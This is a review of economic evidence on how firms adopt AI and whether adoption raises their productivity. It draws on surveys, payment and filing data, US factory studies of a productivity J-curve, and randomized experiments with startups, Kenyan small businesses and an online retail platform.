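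Despite these differences, both surveys show more adoption at larger firms. In the British data, which are the most detailed, Yotzov and colleagues also found more AI use among firms that were younger, paid higher wages or had higher value added per worker. After they adjusted for all these characteristics and industry together, a firm's productivity, size and wages and the age of its directors predicted AI use most reliably. The firm's age mattered less.

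### How deeply firms use AI

In December 2025, interviewers for the European Central Bank (ECB) asked roughly 5,000 firms in 12 euro area countries how intensively they used AI. In *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues report that about 70 percent used it in some way, after weighting firms by their economic importance, which is almost exactly the share Yotzov and colleagues found elsewhere. But only 7 percent described their use as significant, while 31 percent called it moderate and 33 percent said they used AI experimentally or very infrequently.

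Larger European firms are more likely to use AI, but about equally likely to use it heavily. About 87 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with about 60 percent of those with fewer than ten, but 7 to 8 percent of firms in every size class were significant users. Among firms that use AI, very small ones are thus at least as likely as large ones to use it heavily. Significant use varied far more by industry, from 4 percent of firms in construction to 28 percent in information technology and research. Firms founded around or after late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, were also more likely to be heavy users, perhaps because they had no older procedures to replace.

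Respondents decide for themselves what "significant" means, so it helps to compare other measures, such as time spent using AI. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28 percent never used it. In the US survey of individuals, 41 percent used generative AI at work, but only 12 percent had used it every day in the previous week. Use may have become more intensive since. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), a study of German firms in mid-2026, found that 67 percent of respondents used AI at least several times a week, though large firms were overrepresented in its sample.

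Company filings give a stricter measure, because US law forbids listed companies from making materially false statements in them. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, had a language model score the annual reports of the largest US listed companies from 1 (no current use) to 5 (AI embedded across the business), then checked the scores by hand. For 2025, 11 percent scored a 5, and another 10 percent were using AI in production and expected financial results from it. These two groups together had made up 5 percent in 2022. Among technology companies, 62 percent were in the top two groups. The reports of 18 percent of companies showed no evidence of current use, although this group would also include any company that uses AI without telling investors.

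#### What firms pay for

Payment records avoid vague survey answers, but they miss free tools, AI built into other software and systems that firms develop themselves. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) uses payments from 2019 to 2025 by 4.6 million small businesses with Chase accounts. It took about 77 months for 10 percent of the businesses that started in 2019 to have paid for AI at least once, and six months for 10 percent of those that started in 2025.

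Most of this difference comes from when the businesses opened, rather than from new businesses being keener on AI. Seventy-seven months from 2019 is about 2025, so old and new businesses reached 10 percent at about the same time, after cheap generative tools had arrived. New businesses do start paying for AI sooner after opening. Of those that opened in 2025, 6.5 percent paid for AI in their first month, compared with 1.2 percent of those that opened in 2019.

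Most of these businesses spend little on AI. Those that first paid for it in 2024 had a median bill of about $20 a month, which rose to $28 two years later. The median for those that started in 2019 eventually reached $85 to $95. Among businesses that paid for AI, the share paying for three or more services rose from 1 percent in 2019 to 9 percent in 2025, but 72 percent still paid for only one.

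Ramp, a company that sells corporate cards and spending software, finds much wider use of AI among its customers. Ramp's *AI adoption surges past 50%, and it's changing the software market* (2026) puts the share paying for AI at 50.4 percent in spring 2026. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), an investor's comparison of adoption figures, reports that the share was 55.9 percent by September. In JPMorganChase's data, about 12 percent of small businesses paid for generative AI at some point in 2025. Ramp's figures are more recent, which explains some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from the kind of company that chooses Ramp. Ramp also uses its data to promote its products, so it benefits commercially if AI spending seems common and worthwhile.

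The best evidence on how uneven AI spending is across firms of all sizes comes from a survey of finance chiefs. In the March 2026 version, Baslandze and colleagues report both median and average planned spending for 2026.

| | Median firm | Average firm | Average divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 118 | 2,715 | 23 |
| Revenue | $46 million | $3.5 billion | 76 |
| Planned AI spending, 2026 | $35,000 | $8.3 million | 237 |

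A few very large firms raise every average, especially the average for AI spending. Dividing total planned spending by total employees gives about $3,000 per worker, roughly ten times the amount implied by the figures for the median firm. One or two very large firms that build their own AI could account for much of the gap. But in the May revision by Baslandze and colleagues, the median firm with at least 500 employees planned to spend less per worker ($258) than the median smaller firm ($357).

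### What executives think AI has done so far

Few executives have seen much effect from AI yet. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 90 percent said that AI had not changed their firm's employment over the previous three years, and 89 percent said that it had not changed sales per employee. The average reported gain in productivity was 0.29 percent. If the other 11 percent of firms account for all of it, their average gain was about 2.6 percent. Among Census respondents, according to the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), 2.3 percent said AI had increased their employment in the past six months, 2.0 percent said it had reduced it, and the rest reported no change.

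The finance chiefs were more positive, but their answers were inconsistent. When Baslandze and colleagues asked how much AI had raised output per worker in 2025, the average answer was 1.8 percent. They also asked how AI had changed revenue and employment, and those answers imply a productivity gain of their own. For example, a 1 percent rise in revenue and a 0.2 percent cut in employment imply a gain of about 1.2 percent. Calculated this way, the average gain in 2025 was 0.6 percent.

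Baslandze and colleagues think that the benefits are real but take time to reach revenue, and that revenue does not yet reflect some improvements in quality. They point out that the gains executives perceived in 2025 closely match those implied by the executives' revenue and employment forecasts for 2026. This is weak confirmation, because both figures come from the same executives rather than from company accounts. Optimism about a tool they had just bought could equally well explain the gap between the gains they perceived and those visible in revenue.

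Firms with at least 500 employees expected AI to cut their employment by 0.7 percent in 2026, mostly in routine clerical work. Smaller firms expected a very slight increase and planned to add technical staff. Scaled up to the whole economy, this comes to about 500,000 fewer jobs, or less than 0.4 percent of the workforce.

If firms carry out these plans, some workers will move from large firms to small ones, the reverse of what happens in models where the leading AI users expand. Large firms would not necessarily be losing business, since they may sell as much as before with fewer people. A decomposition weighted by employment would then show reallocation lowering productivity, as in the earlier example of a firm that used AI to cut staff.

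### Whether uneven use will widen the gaps between firms

Productivity gaps between firms can widen even as more firms adopt AI. Suppose two firms each produce 100 units per worker without AI. Light use of AI, such as buying some subscriptions, adds 2 percent, and redesigning the firm around AI adds 20 percent. At first only one firm uses AI, lightly, and it is 2 percent ahead. A few years later both firms use AI, but the first has redesigned its work around it and the second uses it lightly. The first firm now produces 120 units per worker and the second 102, a lead of about 18 percent.

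AI use can widen productivity dispersion across an industry only if the heavy users were already ahead. If they were behind, it would help them catch up. The British data suggest that stronger firms use AI more. More productive firms were more likely to use it, and Yotzov and colleagues got consistent results when they looked at how many AI technologies each firm used. The lead may also grow, since Ferrando and colleagues found that significant users in the euro area planned to put a substantially larger share of their investment into AI than non-users did.

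Firms may also be slow to react because they don't know how far behind they are. About 80 percent of the euro area firms underestimated how many of their competitors had invested in AI, by 18 percentage points on average.

Other findings fit the idea less well. In the United States the adoption gap between large firms and the rest isn't closing yet, at least in percentage points. Heavy use is as common among small European firms as among large ones, and the typical small US firm plans to spend more per worker than the typical large one. If differences in intensity do create a gap, it may therefore not be between large and small firms. Much of the variation in use is also between industries. A software company that uses AI heavily won't take customers from a builder that doesn't, because the two don't compete. Use varies within industries too, since even in information technology and research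 9 percent of euro area firms didn't use AI at all.

The effects executives report are also too small to have changed dispersion much. In Syverson's survey, a US factory at the 90th percentile was 1.92 times as productive as one at the 10th. If firms at the top had gained 2.6 percent and firms at the bottom had gained nothing, that ratio would have risen to 1.97.

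## Whether firms that adopt AI become more productive

More productive firms are more likely to use AI, so AI users would outperform other firms even if AI did nothing. Suppose an industry has 50 strong firms that produce 120 units per worker and 50 weak firms that produce 100. Thirty of the strong firms and ten of the weak ones start using AI, and it has no effect on their productivity. The adopters average 115 units per worker and the other firms about 107, a gap of about 8 percent. Economists call this problem selection, and until researchers account for it, such a gap is no evidence that AI raises productivity.

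Researchers can estimate AI's effect on productivity by comparing adopters with similar firms that don't use AI, by finding something that pushes some firms but not others to adopt it, or by following the same firms over time. Studies using these methods have found effects of different sizes, and sometimes in opposite directions, partly because they cover different kinds of AI.

### French firms that buy AI and firms that build it

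Calvino and Fontanelli (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, complementary assets and productivity*, linked a French government survey of about 9,000 firms with at least ten employees to the firms' accounts. The survey asked whether firms had used software or equipment incorporating AI in 2018. AI users were more productive on average, but they were also more likely to have fast broadband, IT specialists, and software for managing customers and planning resources, all of which could raise productivity without AI. When Calvino and Fontanelli adjusted for these differences and for firms' past productivity, the advantage of AI users disappeared.

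Firms that had developed their own AI were the exception. They remained more productive than similar firms even when Calvino and Fontanelli modeled the decision to develop AI and the firm's productivity together, to allow for characteristics missing from the data. In *AI Users Are Not All Alike*, a later version of the study, published in *Research Policy* in 2026, they report a similar split for size. Firms that buy AI are larger than other firms, but their use of other digital technology explains this. Firms that develop AI are larger and younger even after accounting for that use.

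Adjusting for past productivity can also hide part of AI's effect, for example if a firm adopted AI in 2016 and became more productive in 2017 as a result. Adjusting for IT specialists does the same if the firm hired them to run its AI. The French result is therefore good evidence against a large, immediate gain from buying AI, but weaker evidence against a gain that builds up over several years.

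Medical devices provide separate evidence on firms that develop AI, because US regulators must clear each AI device before a company can sell it, which leaves a dated record. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (Shermatov, Robin and Geuna, 2026) estimated that each additional AI device raised labor productivity by about 3 percent at small companies and 5 percent across all companies. For large companies alone, the effect disappeared under a different estimation method. Many companies appear only once in the financial data, so Shermatov and colleagues could not adjust for lasting differences between companies. A successful new product can also raise sales per worker without making production more efficient, so these results are limited evidence about firms that use AI in their own work.

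Most firms now use AI from outside vendors, so the result for buyers is more relevant than the result for developers. But the distinction between the two has become less clear. *From the firm- to the application-level* describes how the accounting and consulting firm KPMG took an AI assistant that SAP sells to anyone and connected it to 200,000 pages of KPMG's own records of past software migrations. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. A survey would count KPMG as a buyer, even though its version of the assistant draws on records that competitors can't buy.

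More recent French surveys suggest that most users have yet to see much benefit. Reuters' *French mid-sized firms adopt AI but see few gains, survey shows* (2026) covers a survey of 534 company heads by the state-backed investment bank Bpifrance. Seventy-seven percent said their firms used generative AI, but only 17 percent of the users, and 23 percent of regular users, reported that it saved time. Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026, which found that firms used generative AI mainly in support functions and expected larger benefits over the next three years.

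Results from other countries are mixed. *Decoding AI* (Calvino and Fontanelli, 2026) reviews earlier research, including a German study that found a positive effect of AI use on productivity and a US study that found no significant relationship. In several other rich countries, the productivity advantage of AI users shrank or vanished after researchers adjusted for firms' digital capabilities. Most of these studies concern predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies, rather than generative AI.

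### Using American adoption to estimate AI's effect in Europe

Adjusting for the characteristics in a dataset can't account for differences between firms that the dataset doesn't record, such as how talented the chief executive is. In principle, researchers can account for these differences with an instrument, which is something that makes a firm more likely to adopt AI but has no other connection to the firm's productivity.

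In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Iñaki Aldasoro, Leonardo Gambacorta and four colleagues used data on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. Their instrument for each European firm's AI adoption was the adoption rate among comparable US firms. That rate should reflect how useful AI is for that kind of business, and should not depend on how well the European firm is run.

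Aldasoro and colleagues found that adopting AI raised firms' labor productivity by 4 percent. An example with invented numbers shows how such a gain can be calculated. Two groups of European firms differ in how many of their US counterparts use AI: 40 percent for the first group and 20 percent for the second. Among the European firms themselves, 35 percent of the first group and 25 percent of the second use AI, and the first group is 0.4 percent more productive. If AI is the only reason for that difference, ten extra adopters per hundred firms raised the group's average productivity by 0.4 percent, so each adopter gained about 4 percent (0.4 / 0.10).

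The method fails if US adoption is related to European productivity in any other way. For example, in both the US and Europe, AI may spread fastest among the kinds of firms that also invest heavily in cloud software. If cloud software accounts for half of the 0.4 percent difference, AI's true effect is 2 percent rather than 4. A worldwide rise in demand for what these firms sell would also make the estimate too high. Competition would make it too low, because European firms may lose sales to American rivals that use AI. The estimate also applies only to firms whose decision to adopt follows the American pattern, not to those that would have adopted anyway.

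Aldasoro and colleagues found no effect on employment and attribute the productivity gain to extra capital per worker. If the exponent on capital in the TFP formula is 0.3, capital per worker would have to rise by about 14 percent to raise output per worker by 4 percent. Few firms spend that much on AI itself, so the adopters were probably buying other equipment and software too, which makes it hard to say how much of the 4 percent gain AI caused. They also found that investments in software, data and training seem to help firms benefit from AI, and that medium and large firms gained most.

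In the US, Baslandze and colleagues found that the productivity gains finance chiefs reported came mainly from higher revenue productivity, linked to innovation and demand, rather than from more capital per worker. Writing about the survey, Waddell and Weitz note that most adopters rent intangible capital from AI providers. That capital belongs to the provider, so it doesn't appear in the adopter's accounts. This may partly explain why the source of gains differs from Europe's, but European firms rent AI as well.

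### AI staff and organization capital

Babina and colleagues measure a firm's AI investment by the share of its employees who have AI skills, which range from older machine learning to generative AI. This measure covers firms that employ people to work on AI but leaves out those that only subscribe to AI services. Earlier research by Babina and other coauthors found that firms investing in AI in the 2010s grew faster without becoming more productive. In the new study, too, AI investment is linked to productivity only in recent years.

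Long (2026), in *Fact of the Week*, a summary for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, reports that firms whose share of AI workers grew faster also became more productive faster. For each standard deviation of faster growth in that share, sales per worker grew by 6.2 percentage points more between 2018 and 2024, and TFP by 7.5 points more, or roughly one extra point a year. A standard deviation is the typical distance of a firm from the average. The link remains with other measures of AI and productivity, and Babina and colleagues ruled out acquisitions, offshoring, earlier productivity trends and the pandemic as explanations.

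Total factor productivity usually grows more slowly than sales per worker because it excludes the effect of extra equipment, but here it grew faster. If both figures describe the same firms, other inputs per worker grew more slowly at firms that hired AI staff than at other firms, which is the opposite of what Aldasoro and colleagues found in Europe.

A firm may also hire AI specialists because its managers already expect it to do well, perhaps because of a promising product on the way. Checking for earlier productivity trends would not reveal this. The study covers only listed companies, and it measures productivity with sales, so part of the measured productivity gain could come from higher markups.

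#### How Babina and colleagues measure organization capital

To find out why productivity rose, Babina and colleagues used workers' job descriptions to identify the jobs that build organization capital. These would presumably include the job of an engineer who turns the company's methods for diagnosing faults into a system everyone can use, because the company keeps the system when the engineer leaves, but not the job of an employee who uses a chatbot to write emails faster.

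Long reports that, by this measure, 58 percent of AI jobs build organization capital, compared with 31 percent of other jobs. The share among AI jobs rose from about half in 2010 to nearly two thirds in 2024, while the share among other jobs stayed at around a third. The productivity gains came from the AI jobs that build organization capital. The rising share would help explain why AI hiring did less for productivity in the 2010s, though the increase seems too small to explain all of the difference. Better AI and the time that know-how takes to accumulate probably mattered too. The measure counts people who work on organization capital whether or not they build anything useful.

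According to Babina, the gains built up over several years and were especially large at firms that began with less organization capital. A company with no written procedure for unusual orders has more to gain from a system that records one than a company with a good manual does. The result is consistent with Beraja and Talamàs's model, in which AI can speed up learning inside firms. But the firms studied were listed companies that hired AI specialists, which a small firm with equally little organization capital may be unable to do.

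### Why productivity can fall before it rises

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson would expect gains to take years to appear. They proposed the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity falls while firms invest in using a new technology and rises when the investment pays off. Imas explains in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that firms divert resources to reorganizing and learning, which are not counted in measured output.

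The fall can reflect investment that goes uncounted or output that is actually lost. Take a firm with 100 workers who each make 100 units a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its processes around AI. If the other 90 carry on as before, the firm makes 9,000 units instead of 10,000, and its measured productivity falls by 10 percent. But the ten workers have also produced something valuable, which the measure leaves out. Now suppose the redesign also causes stoppages and mistakes, so that the other 90 workers make only 80 units each. The firm then makes 1,800 fewer units, and that output is lost for good.

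| | Units made | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the redesign work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| During the redesign, without disruption | 9,000 | 90 | 100 |
| During the redesign, with disruption | 7,200 | 72 | 82 |
| After | 11,000 | 110 | 110 |

*The last column values the redesign work at 1,000 units, which is what the ten workers would otherwise have made.*

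In the third row, measured productivity has fallen by 28 units, 10 from mismeasured investment and 18 from real adjustment costs. The statistics understate how well the economy is doing if AI's early effects are mostly mismeasurement, but if they are mostly adjustment costs, adopters really are producing less for a time, and some may not survive.

### The dip in American factories

The most detailed evidence on the J-curve comes from US manufacturing. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau to collect data on AI at about 28,500 plants in 2021, and also followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012. The AI they studied predates ChatGPT and includes cameras that spot defects and software that predicts when equipment needs maintenance. About 23 percent of US plants used some form of it in 2021. McElheran and colleagues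 combined each plant's uses of AI into an index and measured effects per standard deviation of that index.

Their results show how much selection matters. Before they adjusted for size and industry, a plant with one standard deviation more AI had about 10 percent more value added. The adjustment removed almost all of this advantage. Once they also accounted for management, workers' education and capital, TFP was 1.3 percent lower at the plant with more AI. When they compared the same firms in 2012 and 2017, they found a similar productivity loss of about 1.9 percent and a 2.6 percent fall in sales.

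They also report a much larger TFP loss of 44 percent, estimated with an instrument. The instrument is whether plant managers cited a lack of AI expertise when the 2021 survey asked what had kept them from using AI. Plants whose managers did not cite it used slightly more AI, by 0.083 standard deviations, and had about 6 percent lower labor productivity. If the extra AI caused all of that difference, one standard deviation more AI would cut labor productivity by more than half. The same calculation for TFP gives the 44 percent loss.

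That figure deserves little weight as an estimate for ordinary factories. Only about 12 percent of managers said they lacked AI expertise. They may have thought hardest about using AI, and might also run better plants than average. The gap attributed to AI would then have existed already. McElheran and colleagues tested the instrument on job shops, which make small custom orders, and on companies with a single plant. In these groups, the managers' answers did not predict AI use, and the productivity gap was small too, which is reassuring. But they acknowledge that the estimate describes only the roughly 3 percent of plants that adopted AI because they happened to have the expertise. These plants were much less likely than average to have digitized their information, so they were badly prepared for AI.

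#### Evidence that the losses were real

McElheran and colleagues conclude that the dip reflects costly adjustment and not just mismeasurement. AI use increased the stock of half-finished goods, which tends to build up when stages of production get out of step. Uncounted investment alone would not cause this buildup. Plants that used AI also acquired more robots and reduced their workforces. These findings depend on the same instrument, so their direction is more credible than their size.

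Older plants also lost some of the management practices that had made them productive. At plants at least 25 years old, AI use led to fewer workers reviewing performance figures and fewer knowing the plant's production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that the decline in these practices could account for about half of these plants' productivity loss. At the car plant Syverson studied with Levitt and List, workers wrote problems on whiteboards so that managers could fix them for everyone. If an AI system took over quality control, this routine could seem unnecessary before the system can replace it.

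This appears to contradict Babina and colleagues, who found that AI helps create organization capital. But the two studies agree on which firms benefit most. Listed companies that began with little organization capital gained more than others, and so did young manufacturers, which have had less time to build it. Firms seem to gain more from AI when they have fewer established routines for it to disrupt.

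#### Which manufacturers recovered

Firms that used more AI in 2017 had grown more by 2021. For each additional standard deviation of AI use, employment grew by an extra 0.8 percent over the four years, revenue by 0.5 percent and labor productivity by 0.3 percent. The productivity gain is less than a fifth of the earlier 1.9 percent loss, though the comparison is rough because the two figures measure productivity differently. The average early adopter may still have been worse off in 2021 than if it had not used AI.

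The effects vary greatly with firm age, which the average does not show. The table uses the study's estimates of this variation to calculate the effects for firms of three ages.

| Age of firm | Effect on productivity, 2012–2017 | Extra growth in labor productivity, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.1% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4.0% | 0.0% |

*Effects are per standard deviation of AI use.*

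On these estimates, firms younger than about 13 years had no dip, while a 50-year-old firm had a deep one and had not recovered by 2021. Strategy also mattered. A firm with an average emphasis on entering new markets lost about 2.5 percent, while one with an emphasis a standard deviation above average lost only about 1 percent. Competing on low prices did not reduce the loss in this way. Plants that did not use AI also appeared to become more productive when other plants in the same company used it, so data on single plants may understate the company's gain.

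The figures for later growth include only firms that survived until 2021. They leave out any firm that closed because of the dip, so the recovery looks stronger than it was. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge this and expect some remaining bias in AI's favor. If AI pushed some older firms out of business and younger ones took their customers, the resulting gain would count as reallocation, even though it began with a change inside firms.

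A firm that buys a few chatbot subscriptions does not have to stop a production line, so its productivity should dip much less. The factory results are a better guide to what might happen when established companies redesign their work around AI, which few have done so far.

### Whether AI widens the gaps between firms

AI's effect on productivity dispersion depends on which firms adopt it and how much each adopter gains. In the example at the start of this section, 60 percent of the strong firms and 20 percent of the weak ones adopted AI. If AI now raises every adopter's productivity by 4 percent, the strong firms' average lead over the weak ones grows from 20 to about 22 percent. The lead would shrink only if the weak adopters gained more than 12 percent each, over three times the strong adopters' 4 percent.

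The European evidence suggests that AI widens productivity gaps between firms, since larger firms both adopt it more often and gain more from it. The French evidence also suggests wider gaps, because building AI takes skills that weaker firms tend to lack. Firms with little organization capital gain more from AI, which could narrow the gaps, but only if their larger gains make up for their lower adoption. The evidence from American factories is consistent with either wider or narrower gaps, since young firms gained on old ones but were not necessarily less productive before.

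Firms that adopt later may also benefit less. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (Agyekum, 2026) proposes testing this by grouping firms by how much of their work AI could do. If productivity is 1 percent higher in a group where 30 percent of firms use AI than in one where 10 percent do, each additional adopter has gained about 5 percent. If productivity is another 0.4 percent higher in a group with 50 percent adoption, the next adopters have gained only 2 percent. Agyekum has so far tried the method only on synthetic data and plans to apply it to Canadian firms. If gains do fall this way, late adopters would stay permanently behind, unless the early adopters' lead came mostly from customers they took from rivals and could not keep.

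For now, AI is probably widening the productivity gaps between firms slightly, mainly because stronger firms use it more. The studies agree less about how it raises productivity. Aldasoro and colleagues find that workers produce more because they have more capital. If so, other firms could get much of the gain by making the same investments. Babina and colleagues trace the gain to know-how that firms build themselves, which is harder to copy and would give the leaders a more lasting advantage.

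## What randomized experiments on firms show

Choosing by lottery which firms get AI can remove the problem of selection, because well-run firms are then no more likely to get it than badly run ones. Any sizable difference that later appears between firms that got AI and firms that didn't is probably due to AI. But most experiments on AI have randomized workers rather than firms, and a gain for workers can be much larger or smaller than the gain for their employer.

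### Why results for workers do not carry over to firms

The best-known study of workers is *Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, which covers customer-support agents at a company that was introducing an AI tool to suggest replies. Agents with the tool resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour, and the least experienced agents gained most. The company introduced the tool in stages and managers chose which agents got it first, so this was not a true randomized experiment. It compared agents who had the tool with agents who did not have it yet. *The Cybernetic Teammate* was a randomized experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. People working alone with AI developed product ideas as good as those from teams without it.

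Neither result shows how much more the company could produce. Suppose a software firm spends four weeks building each feature and then four weeks testing it with customers. If AI halves the building time, an experiment on the programmers would show that their productivity had doubled, but the firm would finish a feature every six weeks instead of every eight, a gain of only a third. The firm could gain more by testing several features at once, but an experiment on individual programmers would not show that gain either.

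Measuring individual workers' performance can also understate the gain from AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a telemarketing experiment in which an AI chatbot filtered out uninterested customers. Less skilled agents then took longer over each task because the chatbot had taken over the routine work and left them only the harder cases.

The finding that AI helps inexperienced workers most is not evidence that it will help weak firms catch up. Suppose two support companies each have equal numbers of experts and novices. At Company A, experts resolve four problems an hour and novices resolve two. At Company B, experts resolve three and novices resolve 1.5. If AI lets novices close half the gap with the experts at their own company, average output per worker rises by a sixth at both companies, and Company B remains 25% less productive than Company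 A.

| | Expert's output relative to novice's, with AI | Average at A | Average at B | A's output relative to B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither company uses AI | – | 3.0 | 2.25 | 1.33 |
| Both use AI | 1.33 | 3.5 | 2.63 | 1.33 |
| Only A uses AI | 1.33 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 1.56 |

Without AI, an expert at either company resolves twice as many problems as a novice. AI sharply narrows the gap between experts and novices wherever it is used, but the gap between the companies stays the same if both use it and widens if only A does. The companies would converge if B employed more novices, or if the AI taught B's staff what A's experts know, which a tool that learns from a company's own best workers will not do.

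### Startups that learned where to use AI

In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) randomized 515 startups in a three-month program run by the business school INSEAD. They tested whether firms gain little from AI because they do not know where in the business to use it.

Every startup in both groups received about $25,000 in credits and tools from companies such as OpenAI and Google Cloud, plus three hours of technical training a week, according to *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, Buteau's summary of the experiment. The two groups attended different weekly one-hour workshops. The 260 control firms learned standard startup skills, such as working out who their customers are. The 255 treated firms studied companies that had reorganized around AI, including one that had automated all eight steps of collecting payments from customers. The experiment therefore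 measures what firms gain from learning how to use AI, but not what they gain from having access to it.

| Outcome | Effect on treated firms |
|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | +44% (2.7 more per firm) |
| Tasks completed | +12% |
| Likelihood of acquiring paying customers | +18% (11 percentage points) |
| Revenue | 1.9 times the control group's |
| Outside capital sought | −39.5% (about $220,000 less) |
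| Demand for labor | No change |

The extra uses were mostly in product development and strategy. Both groups used AI about equally for research and writing.

Treated firms had almost twice the revenue and no more demand for labor, which suggests a large gain in productivity. However, the figure for capital is what founders said they wanted to raise, not what they used. Treated firms may also have used up more of their free AI credits, which revenue doesn't reflect. The program lasted about ten weeks, and founders reported much of the data themselves. In November 2026, *Startups given examples of AI workflows found more uses for the technology* (Nordqvist, 2026) still described the paper as preliminary.

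Kim and colleagues also estimated that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26 percent. This isn't separate evidence, because 26 percent compounded over 2.7 uses is about 1.9 times, which is the main result. The estimate also assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by leading firms to use AI in more ways, but founders who spent weeks studying successful companies may have learned other things from them.

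#### Whether a few firms produced the average

Revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so the average gain is a poor guide to how a typical startup fared. In a hypothetical example with ten firms in each group, five firms in each group earn nothing. The other five earn $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $5,000 and $9,000 in the control group, and $1,000, $2,000, $4,000, $8,000 and $23,000 in the treated group. Treated firms earn 1.9 times as much in total, but the top firm accounts for $14,000 of the extra $18,000, and seven of the ten treated firms earn no more than the control firms of the same rank.

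Startup revenue is so small at this stage that a handful of sales can have a large effect. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* mentions one participant that went from nothing to $40,000 in revenue during the program with four customers. The 11-point rise in the share of firms with paying customers is more reassuring because it amounts to about 28 of the 255 treated firms, too many for a few exceptional firms to explain.

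The firms that ended up at the top had not necessarily started ahead. *The Mapping Problem*, a blog post by thinkingaides that quotes the full paper, reports that firms that started with more customers, revenue or other signs of progress gained no more than the rest, and neither did those whose founders had technical backgrounds. The effect on acquiring customers was larger among firms that started with none. So the workshops seem to have widened the range of outcomes without simply adding to existing leads, although such differences are hard to detect in a sample of 515 firms that varied so widely.

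### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a very different pattern from an earlier experiment. In 2023, the researchers used Facebook advertisements to recruit 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, such as fast-food stalls and poultry farms. Half got a WhatsApp adviser that used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and answered each question with three to five suggestions. The other half got a standard business guide. Earlier research suggested few would read the guide, but giving both groups some help made it less likely that the AI group would report better results just because it had received help.

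Otis and colleagues surveyed the owners three times before the experiment and four times in the two months after it began. They combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index of performance.

| Businesses | Effect, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 | +3% to +4% |
| Below the median before the experiment | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | Nearly −10% |
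| Above the median before the experiment | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 | +15% |

The average effect is too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence that weak businesses did worse is stronger than the evidence that strong ones did better, because the confidence interval for strong businesses includes zero. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant. If both estimates are right, a strong business that had earned three times as much as a weak one would now earn about 3.8 times as much.

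The result has held up better than the first explanation for it. In 2024, Otis and colleagues thought that weak businesses did worse because they asked about harder problems, such as how to avoid bankruptcy. In the version later published in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, they conclude that weak and strong businesses asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. In their appendix's example, an owner with good judgment passes over a generic suggestion to cut prices, which loses money, and picks a specific one to rent out new gaming accessories, which makes money.

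GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model might give fewer bad suggestions. Better advice would reduce the losses of owners who choose badly, but it would not necessarily narrow the gap between them and owners who choose well, because those who choose well might gain even more.

### Generative AI in online retail

Retail experiments offer much larger samples, but they randomize customers or products within a single company. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report seven such experiments from 2023 and 2024 at a large platform where customers worldwide buy mainly from small sellers. They had detailed sales data for five of the experiments.

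| What AI did | What the comparison group got | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| Answered questions before a purchase | A message that no help was available | +16.3% |
| Interpreted search queries | Basic translation | +2.9% |
| Wrote product descriptions | Human descriptions, where they existed | +2.1% |
| Wrote marketing messages | Standard messages written by staff | +1.6%* |
| Wrote titles for Google advertisements | The sellers' own titles | −4.5%* |

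*\*Not statistically significant.*

In the other two experiments, the company's own analysts found that AI raised the success rate in card payment disputes by 15 percent and that live translation raised customer satisfaction by 5.2 percent.

AI helped most where the company had been doing little. The chatbot's 16.3 percent gain is relative to no service. In a separate trial against human agents, the chatbot alone made no detectable difference. AI-written product descriptions raised sales by 6.5 percent for items that had little or no text, but had no significant effect for items that already had a full description.

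This suggests that small sellers who can't afford to answer customers in twenty languages would gain more than large ones who can. The direct evidence is weak, though. Fang and colleagues compared sellers by size and experience in the three experiments that included outside sellers, which covered search, marketing messages and advertisements. The estimated gains were often larger for small and new sellers, but most differences were not statistically significant. The chatbot and description experiments covered only goods the platform sold itself. The clearest difference was among buyers. Those who had bought little on the platform before increased their spending most.

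These results concern sales and leave out the cost of building and running the AI. Fang and colleagues put the total gain at about $5 per customer per year, assuming the effects last and can be added together. The extra sales came mostly from more people buying, and the amount each buyer spent did not change detectably. Returns and ratings did not get worse, so there is no sign that AI misled people into buying things they didn't want. One of the researchers worked for the platform during the project and two were paid consultants to it.

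### Whether AI helps weak firms or rewards strong ones

The experiments are easier to reconcile if the effect of AI depends on how much judgment a firm needs to benefit from it. The retail chatbot did a job that nobody had been doing, without requiring a decision from any seller. AI used this way should help firms that lack staff or expertise. The AI adviser in Kenya gave users options of mixed quality and let them choose, which favored owners who already ran their businesses well.

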